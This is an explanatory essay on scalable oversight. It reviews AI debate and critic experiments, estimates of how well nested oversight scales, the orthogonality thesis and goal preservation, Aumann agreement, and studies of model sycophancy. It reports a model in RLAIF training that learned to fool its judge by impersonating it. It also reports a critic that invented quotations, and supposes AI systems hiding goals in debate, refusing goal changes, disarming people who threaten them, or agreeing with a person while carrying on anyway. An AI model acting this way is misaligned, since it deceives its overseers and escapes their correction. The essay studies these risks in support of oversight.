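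Carro and colleagues chose ten scientific and technical subjects that few people know about, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules), and gave their debaters no hidden text. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of each debate, in three turns of up to 100 words per side, and also acted as the consultant. The researchers recruited human judges from Prolific and arranged for about half to start with a false general belief about the subject. Each judge chose between two specific statements before and after the arguments.

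| Judge | What it heard | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Debate | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | Debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only three of these changes were statistically significant: the improvements by GPT-5.2 and by people who heard a debate, and the decline by Gemma.

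The human result is encouraging but weaker than it looks. The people who heard debates started below 50% accuracy, so guessing again would have raised them to about 50%. The percentages are also consistent with groups of only 92 people for debate and 80 for consultancy, and a nine-point difference in final scores between groups that small could be chance. A more useful finding may be that confident judges were more reliable. After a debate, 75% of the people who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right. A supervisor could act on confident verdicts and send the rest for further checks, though only about 28% of the verdicts were that confident.

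The AI judges probably knew many of the facts already, so debate had little to add. This doesn't explain why Gemma, the weakest model in the table, got so much worse. It may not have been able to tell good arguments from bad ones. Debate also failed to correct Claude Sonnet 4 when the researchers instructed it to start from a false belief. Its accuracy fell from 13% before the debate to 8% afterwards.

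### When a critic helps

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when a second arguer is useful. A strong model solved a programming problem or visual logic puzzle and argued for its solution. A second copy of the model, acting as a critic, said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The judge could see the whole problem, so the critic had no hidden information to reveal.

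The table shows how much adding the critic improved the judge's verdicts compared with consultancy, measured by macro-F1 on a scale of 0 to 100. Macro-F1 gives equal weight to recognizing correct and incorrect solutions.

| Arguing model | Judge | Task | Change with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 |
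| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 |

The first gain shrank to 7.3 points when the researchers gave the judge simpler instructions.

In the three pairings with large gains, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections for itself. In the other two, the critic was no better at this than the judge, and the judge tended to repeat what the critic said. For example, reviewers found that gpt-oss-20B had done its own checking in 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 31% with one.

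Both conditions held or failed together in all five pairings, so the study can't show whether either alone would be enough. They make sense together, though, because a judge doesn't need to think of an input that makes a program fail, but she does need to be able to try it once the critic suggests it. Further rounds of argument mattered very little. Where the critic helped, judges who read only the opening statements reached the same verdict as those who also read the rebuttals 94% to 99% of the time.

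In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had two expert models that disagreed look for the premise or step their disagreement depended on, instead of competing. Either model could change its answer. Weak judges were right 62.1% of the time, compared with 49.2% when the experts had to defend their original answers.

Such a gain doesn't require the judge to understand more. Suppose the experts end up agreeing on the right answer in 50% of cases, agree on the wrong one in 30% and still disagree in the other 20%. A judge who accepts any answer they agree on and otherwise tosses a coin will be right 60% of the time without understanding the arguments. Jiang and colleagues study cases where at least one expert starts with the right answer. They also assume that the experts follow their instructions, so their method, while promising with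 honest experts, doesn't protect a judge from dishonest ones.

### Training arguers against a weak judge

Carro, Elasky and their colleagues didn't train the models they used for these debates, so the models had little chance to learn a judge's weaknesses. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) gave a model that chance in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, by training a model in Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash class on mathematics problems. In RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), another model's verdicts supply the training score. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed the same throughout.

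When the model argued alone, it learned to fool the judge. About 30% of the way through training, roughly 90% of its answers contained commentary impersonating the judge or another participant. Its score kept rising while its accuracy fell, which is a form of specification gaming.

The researchers then trained a critic alongside it, and the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without it, while a model trained on the true answers reached 77.3%. The critic therefore closed about 45% of the gap:

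(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 0.45

With the critic, accuracy stayed near its peak instead of declining. This matters more than the modest gain in peak accuracy, because developers who use this kind of training don't usually know the right answers and so can't tell when to stop training.

The critic learned to exploit the judge too. In early trials it won almost every debate by writing at great length, so Kenton and colleagues limited it to 150 words. Much of AI persuaders' lead over humans also came from writing more. Even with the limit, the critic began quibbling about the wording of problems, although one version of its instructions told it to confirm correct solutions. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations and errors.

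Letting the first model reply partly made up for the weaker judge. Elasky and colleagues, by contrast, found that rebuttals add little. The results may differ because a critic trained to win makes more false accusations that need an answer.

In another test, the researchers rewarded a critic for leading the judge to the correct verdict. The critic improved only slowly, though a separate test showed that the model could learn to recognize correct solutions. Knowing the truth and getting a weak judge to accept it seem to be quite different skills. This is a problem for debate because the honest side needs both.

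### Estimating what happens as the gap grows

None of these experiments involves a gap in ability as large as the one between a person and a system that far surpasses all people. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate how supervision changes as the gap grows. They gave each AI model one rating as a debater and another as a judge. They then used the Elo formula, which also forecasts chess results, to calculate the judge's chance of choosing the right answer from the gap between the debaters' rating and the judge's.

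They plotted these ratings against each model's general ability, taken from a public ranking based on people's preferences between chatbots. They theorize that skill at any task stays flat until a system is able enough to attempt it, then rises in a straight line, and levels off once extra ability stops helping, as in tic-tac-toe.

In debates about common misconceptions, more capable models were better judges but no better at misleading judges. Supporters of debate would hope for this result, because the advantages of two equally strong debaters should roughly cancel out. It also suggests that developers should use their most capable trusted model as the judge. However, on one of the four sets of questions, general ability made little difference in either role.

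Engels and colleagues also considered supervision in stages, where a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks one stronger still. Every stage has to succeed, so two stages with a 90% chance each give 81% overall. They estimated that debate with the best number of stages would succeed 51.7% of the time across a gap of 400 points in general ability, compared with 50% for a judge who tossed a coin. Their estimates were lower for larger gaps.

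The estimate comes from short debates between models not trained for the task, and better protocols might do much better. But the estimate gives little reason to think the forms of debate tested so far would be enough to supervise a far more capable system.

### Which questions a judge can check

The safest questions are those where the judge can check the whole answer mechanically. If a system writes a mathematical proof in a formal language, a simple program can verify every line, and a human only has to make sure that the theorem is the one she wanted proved. The same system might prove that a bridge will carry a certain load according to an engineering model. The proof wouldn't show that the model's assumptions about the riverbed were correct, so someone would still have to drill to check them.

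Debate is most useful when the evidence is long but each piece is easy to understand. Suppose a system claims that a 3,000-page contract contains no penalty clause. If there is one, an opponent can win by quoting it, and the judge needs to read only that clause. She depends on the opponent to find the clause and to try to win.

A forecast that depends on many weak pieces of evidence, such as whether two countries will go to war, is much harder to judge because no single sentence or step settles it. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters could state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack only the overstated ones. This might help, but a judge would still have to combine the points, and people often do that badly. Debate also can't supply a decisive fact that is missing altogether, such as how a covered coin landed if nobody will uncover it.

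Moral questions may have no agreed answer against which to score the judge. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, held debates on 145 questions of morality and opinion. Models were more persuasive when they defended the view they had expressed beforehand, which supports the idea that insincerity is a handicap. But when another model compared the arguments directly, it rated the insincere ones higher in quality. The second speaker also had a significant advantage when the debaters took turns, though speaking order has nothing to do with who is right.

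Questions about the debaters themselves are especially difficult. If a developer asks two copies of a system whether it has a hidden goal, both may have one and care more about concealing it than about winning the debate. They may also share an honest mistake. If two copies of KataGo had debated whether a ring of stones was safe, neither would have mentioned the attack that was about to capture it.

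### A test with a very large gap

The most informative experiment would keep the same judges while the debaters became much stronger. This is already possible in chess. People rated about 1000 could judge which of two moves is better in a difficult position. Two language models, consulting equally strong chess programs, would argue for different moves. Each could show at most five moves of play, so the judge couldn't just wait for checkmate. The experimenters would get the right answer from a much longer computer search.

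The experimenters would then raise the strength of both programs from 1500 to 3500. If the judges' accuracy stayed well above their accuracy alone or after consultancy, debate would still help judges rated 2,500 points below the programs. If it fell towards 50%, the added strength would have helped the liar more than the truth-teller. The experiment would need about 1,500 judgements at each strength level to have a good chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 55%.

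The debaters should first train against similar judges for long enough to learn the judges' weaknesses, and some debates should have no word limit. Otherwise a good result might only show that the models hadn't yet learned to exploit people. A separate set of debates should use problems like the 600-digit number, where the experimenters know the answer but neither debater can find the flaw. Chess positions alone would be too easy a test of obfuscation, because a strong program can usually find the move that refutes a bad one.

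## Whether a human can argue a stronger agent out of its course

A human who tries to talk a stronger agent out of a plan has to supply the argument and let the agent judge it, whereas in a debate between AI systems she only has to judge the arguments. A very capable agent should quickly recognize a sound objection, which helps her, but it is hard for her to find one that the agent hasn't already considered.

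### What an argument can change

An argument can change the information state I in the choice formula by supplying a fact or consequence the agent hadn't worked out, but it doesn't change the goal U.

Suppose an AI system runs a port, and its goal is to handle as many ships as possible. It can either dredge the channel or buy a crane. It estimates that dredging has a 90% chance of making room for 100 more ships a year and a 10% chance of adding none, for an average of 90. The crane would certainly add 80. A harbour pilot tells the system that dredging will destroy a seagrass meadow. The system may believe her and dredge anyway, because its goal gives seagrass no weight. She then reports a wreck that lowers the chance of success to 85%. The wreck is relevant to the goal, but dredging would still add 85 ships on average, more than the crane. She will change the system's decision only if she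 can bring the chance below 80%.

If the pilot knows the agent's goal, she knows which facts to look for. For example, if a court would halt the dredging to protect the seagrass, she should mention the court.

Such facts become rarer as the capability gap widens. Suppose she knows 20 relevant facts and the system has a 10% chance of having missed each one, independently of the others. The chance that she can tell it something new is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. If the system has a 1% chance of missing each fact, that falls to about 18%, and at 0.1% it falls to about 2%. She will probably run out of new inferences before she runs out of new observations, because a better reasoner with the same information will already have drawn most of the conclusions she could offer, but it still won't know what she saw from her boat this morning.

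The system also has to believe her. If it knows she wants to stop the dredging whatever the facts, her claim about a wreck should hardly sway it. A sonar image it can check would be much more persuasive.

### Whether intelligence brings good goals

In 2012, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. If the thesis is right, the pilot can't assume that a sufficiently intelligent system would come to care about the seagrass for its own sake.

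In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends a narrower version of the orthogonality thesis. He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as wanting to be less capable, and goals too complicated for an agent to use. In one argument, he imagines an oracle, a superintelligence that accurately answers questions about the consequences of decisions. If someone connected the oracle to a human-level system with any goal, that system would ask what each action would lead to and choose the one that served its goal best. The pair would then act as a superintelligence with that goal. Anyone who rejects the thesis has to explain why nobody could build such a pair.

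The orthogonality thesis concerns what is possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a forum post, criticizes people who conclude that badly motivated AI is likely because it is possible. Armstrong draws only the practical lesson that designers can't count on an AI to have good goals just because it is intelligent.

Other philosophers have argued that rational agents would respond to moral reasons. Alan Gewirth claimed in 1978 that every agent must demand freedom and well-being for itself, since it needs them to act, and can't consistently deny them to other agents. András Kornai later applied this argument to AI. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argued in 2022 that if people can ask whether their goals make sense, a superintelligence could too. Peter Railton suggested in 2020 that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to ethical considerations may depend on each other.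 If so, it might be hard to build a system with one ability but not the other.

In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung replies that understanding morality is different from caring about it. A system that wanted only to make paperclips might write excellent ethics papers but have no motive to act on them. A similar reply works against Gewirth, because an agent can want freedom without claiming that anyone owes it freedom.

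Olle Häggström described a way to close this gap in 2018. If there are objective moral truths, a superintelligence would know them, and anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is motivated to do it, then a superintelligence would be motivated to act morally. In a 2020 survey of specialists in the foundations of ethics, about 65% accepted or leaned towards the claim that there are objective moral truths, and 41% accepted or leaned towards the claim about motivation. If the two views were unrelated, about 27% would hold both, but Dung thinks that people who believe in objective moral truths are more likely to reject the claim about motivation.

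Dung answers that the third claim is about what counts as a moral judgement. If a system says that killing is wrong and then kills everyone, people who accept the claim will conclude that the system never sincerely judged killing to be wrong, but that would not make the system any less dangerous.

This answer refutes the attempted proof that a superintelligence must be moral. Railton's suggestion still stands as a claim about what is likely, since systems that learn from human writing might usually pick up some human concerns along with human knowledge. Moral arguments could persuade such a system by appealing to those concerns. If the port system already cared about wildlife, news of the seagrass would be relevant to it.

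### Why an agent would protect its goal

Suppose a system wants to preserve old manuscripts and expects to save 900 out of 1,000. Its owners propose to make it want a full reading room instead, and it predicts that it would then save only 500. It judges the proposal by its present goal, so it has a reason to refuse even if it expects to be quite content with the new one. This is why lists of steps that serve many different goals include protecting one's current goal.

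People sometimes change their final goals after reflection. Dung suggests that people's real final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which they don't revise. This is doubtful, since hunger strikers put a cause ahead of food. He also suggests that an AI system's goals may come from a process separate from its reasoning. That fits a chess program better than a language model, whose training shapes its goals and beliefs together.

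Even an agent with a clear, fixed goal can sometimes have reason to change course. If a donor promised to save 950 manuscripts in return for the system accepting the new goal, accepting would serve its old one. A goal can also leave room for correction. A system whose goal is to do whatever its owners would want after careful thought will change its plans, but not its goal, when it learns more about their wishes. Stuart Russell has proposed building AI systems of this kind, which start out unsure of what people want and learn it from them.

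### When rational parties must agree

Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two rational people can't agree to disagree if they have a common prior and their current estimates are common knowledge. A common prior means that they would assign the same probabilities if they had the same information. Common knowledge means that each knows both estimates, knows that the other knows them, and so on without end. *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015) states the result this way: if it is common knowledge that one person gives an event probability p and the other gives it q, then p = q.

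An example shows how stating estimates can produce agreement. Someone hides a coin under one of nine numbered cups, each equally likely. Ann and Bob want to know the chance that it is under cup 3 or cup 4. Ann learns only whether it is under cups 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9. Bob learns only whether it is under cups 1–4, 5–8 or 9. Each knows how the other's cups are grouped.

The coin is under cup 1. Ann says one-third, Bob says one-half, and Ann says one-third again. If she had known that the coin was under one of cups 4–6, Bob's answer would have shown her that it was under cup 4, and she would now be certain. Her unchanged answer therefore shows Bob that it isn't under cup 4, and he moves to one-third as well.

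Scott Aaronson showed in *The Complexity of Agreement* that people with a common prior can get close to agreement quickly by exchanging estimates like this. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) replaces the common prior with calibration, which roughly means that each side's estimates are right on average, given what the other side has just said. A human and a model that meet this condition over enough days will come within ε of each other on all but a share δ of those days, after at most

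2 / (ε²δ)

rounds of conversation. To get within 10 percentage points on 90% of days, they need at most 2,000 rounds. This is a worst case, and real conversations might need far fewer.

A human and an AI system may not meet Aumann's conditions. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025) points out that we can't expect an AI system to share a prior with every person on every task. Aaronson defends common priors by asking why anyone should favour their own, when for all they know it was swapped with someone else's at birth. This is a good reason for people to doubt their priors, but it doesn't give two parties the same one. The exchange also has to be honest, because if Ann could gain by misleading Bob, he might learn nothing from her repeated answer.

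Even when the theorem applies, it may not help a human who wants to change the agent's mind. If the agent already knows everything she knows, her estimate gives it no new information, and she is the one who has to revise her estimate. The theorem also concerns only beliefs, and agents with the same beliefs can still want different outcomes, as chess opponents do when they agree about who is winning.

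### Offers and threats

The pilot argues about what dredging would lead to as things stand, but the port's owners can change the outcome of each choice. If they promise to send 15 extra ships a year in return for buying the crane, the crane's value rises from 80 ships to 95, and the system should choose it over dredging, which is worth 90. They could also threaten to switch the system off if it dredges, so that it would handle no extra ships. Dredging would then be worth less than the crane's original 80 if the system put the chance of a shutdown above one in nine.

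Neither threats nor offers change the agent's final goal. In Armstrong's example, a person with a gun to their head will work hard at whatever the gunman demands, but their final goal is simply not to get shot. The gunman's influence lasts only as long as the threat does. A threat also gives a stronger agent a reason to disarm whoever made it, and it may find a way they didn't foresee. An offer is safer in this respect, though the agent may try to collect the payment without doing its part.

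### How language models respond to disagreement

Researchers have often tested what language models do when a user disputes their answers. They call undue agreement with the user sycophancy. According to *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), Philippe Laban and colleagues found in 2023 that asking "Are you sure?" changed 46% of answers, averaged across ten models and seven tasks. But a change can be an improvement, so newer studies count the right answers that models abandon separately from the wrong ones they correct.

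In *Certainty robustness*, Saadat and Nemzer (2026) gave four models 200 mathematics and reasoning questions and replied to each answer with either "Are you sure?" or "You are wrong!", without giving a reason. The table shows percentages calculated from their counts.

| Model | Right answers dropped, "Are you sure?" | Right answers dropped, "You are wrong!" | Wrong answers fixed, "Are you sure?" | Wrong answers fixed, "You are wrong!" |
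|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 8% | 23% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7% | 71% | 14% | 16% |
| GPT-5.2 | 54% | 23% | 9% | 16% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 8% | 19% | 9% | 14% |

GPT-5.2 gave up more than half its right answers when the user asked whether it was sure, but fewer than a quarter when the user said it was wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the reverse. Neither pattern looks like a response to reasons, since the user gave none. The study didn't measure how often the models would change an answer without a challenge, so some of the changes may be due to chance.

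In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) replayed conversations with eleven models about 760,000 times, with the user's objection and, as a control, without it. On moral questions, GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38 percentage points more often than in the control when the user stated the opposite opinion, but only five points more often when the user mildly questioned the answer. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the increase was 13 points when the user stated the opposite opinion and 22 when the user mildly questioned the answer. Objections changed the models' answers much more on questions where those answers already varied from one attempt to the next.

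### Better arguments or trained deference

Huang and Zhang also asked six of the models for the result of running a small program, which had a known answer. When a user disagreed, Claude Sonnet 4.6 often redid the calculation. It wrote out calculations in 15% of its replies when there was no objection and in 70% to 91% under four of the six polite objections, and roughly nine in ten of those replies ended on the right answer. It abandoned wrong answers far more often than right ones.

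The same objection that prompted the other model to check its work led Haiku 4.5 to defer. When Haiku replied without showing any calculation, it switched its answer 98% of the time, and overall it dropped right answers more often than wrong ones.

How much a model can reason before answering again may explain part of the difference. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), two small models abandoned about 42% of their right answers under pressure and corrected only about 13% of their wrong ones. *Not One Belief* (2026) also found that empty challenges made models abandon right answers without correcting wrong ones. But *Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that the balance between giving in and self-correcting depends on how much a model may write before it answers again. When models had room to reason, even an objection with no new information could help them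 correct themselves.

Training is a likely source of the deference. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found that human raters sometimes preferred agreeable answers to correct ones, and that training on such preferences could make models more sycophantic.

Training a model to resist pressure may also make it worse at accepting good evidence. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested four small models. Unsupported pressure overturned 17% to 74% of right answers, depending on the model. A reference note containing evidence corrected 54% to 64% of wrong answers, but only 40% to 56% when the user presented the same note as their own opinion. The researchers then trained the models to resist pressure. In one case, Llama 3.1 8B gave in 33 percentage points less often on a fact-checking task, but it also became about 50 points less likely to correct itself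 when it saw evidence.

A model that rarely gives in to false claims can also be bad at accepting valid corrections. *Geometric Parrots* (2026) challenged models on questions about images. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave in to false claims least often, but it also accepted the fewest corrections. Grok 4.6 gave in almost as rarely and accepted many more corrections.

### Whether stronger models give way less

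Early evidence suggested that larger models deferred more to users. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) recounts a study by Ethan Perez and colleagues in which larger models more often repeated the answer a user preferred. Recent results on factual questions mostly show larger models deferring less.

De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026), in *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested 56 open models with between 0.3 and 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Each model chose between a true answer it already favoured and a false one that the prompt endorsed. The models switched to the false answer 17% of the time when the user was very unsure of it, 47% when the user was very sure, 55% when the prompt cited an expert, and 33% when they were offered money for it. They switched less than 1% of the time when the prompt included the same kinds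 of social detail but didn't endorse an answer.

De Marez and colleagues measure how strongly a model favours the truth by

S = log(P(true answer) / P(false answer))

The model switches answers if pressure lowers S, the natural log-odds it gives the true answer, below zero. If pressure lowers S by 2, a model that gave the true answer a probability of 80% drops from 1.4 to −0.6 and switches, while one that gave it 95% drops from 2.9 to 0.9 and does not. Among models trained to follow instructions, larger ones switched less often because they favoured the true answer more strongly and pressure moved them less. Below about 7 billion parameters, instruction training sometimes made models much easier to sway.

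*Reclaim Evaluation* (2026) found a similar difference when models were given the original source. Leading models resisted four rounds of false correction and an invented source 90% to 100% of the time, while a model with 8 billion parameters did so at most 27% of the time. But ability isn't the only influence, since in Saadat and Nemzer's study GPT-5.2 was far more accurate than Llama 4 Scout and also far more likely to change its answer when asked "Are you sure?".

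Capable models can still give way in longer conversations. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla, 2026) compared models available in October 2025 with their successors from February 2026. The researchers disputed basic facts, such as that the Earth is round, without offering evidence against them. The newer models generally held out longer, but every model gave way at least once. The test was strict, since a model failed if it abandoned a belief, or merely suspended judgement, in even one of five runs. Sokol and colleagues concluded that the models held on while they could rebut the challenges and gave way when they no longer could. A person in the same position might keep the belief and admit to having no answer, though the study didn't test people.

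If stronger systems have more rebuttals, humans will find it harder to talk them out of true beliefs, and probably out of mistaken beliefs that the systems can defend well. A very capable system could keep deferring to humans if training kept rewarding it for doing so, but a supervisor shouldn't rely on this. A system that gives way to anyone who objects will also give way to people who are wrong, and developers are already trying to remove this tendency.

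These experiments also measure what models say, but the pilot wants the dredging to stop. A system could agree with her that the plan is a mistake and then carry it out. If it had a reason to placate her, it might agree because that was the easiest way to end the conversation. She should therefore check whether the dredgers have stopped, and the port's owners should keep a way to stop them that doesn't depend on persuading the system.
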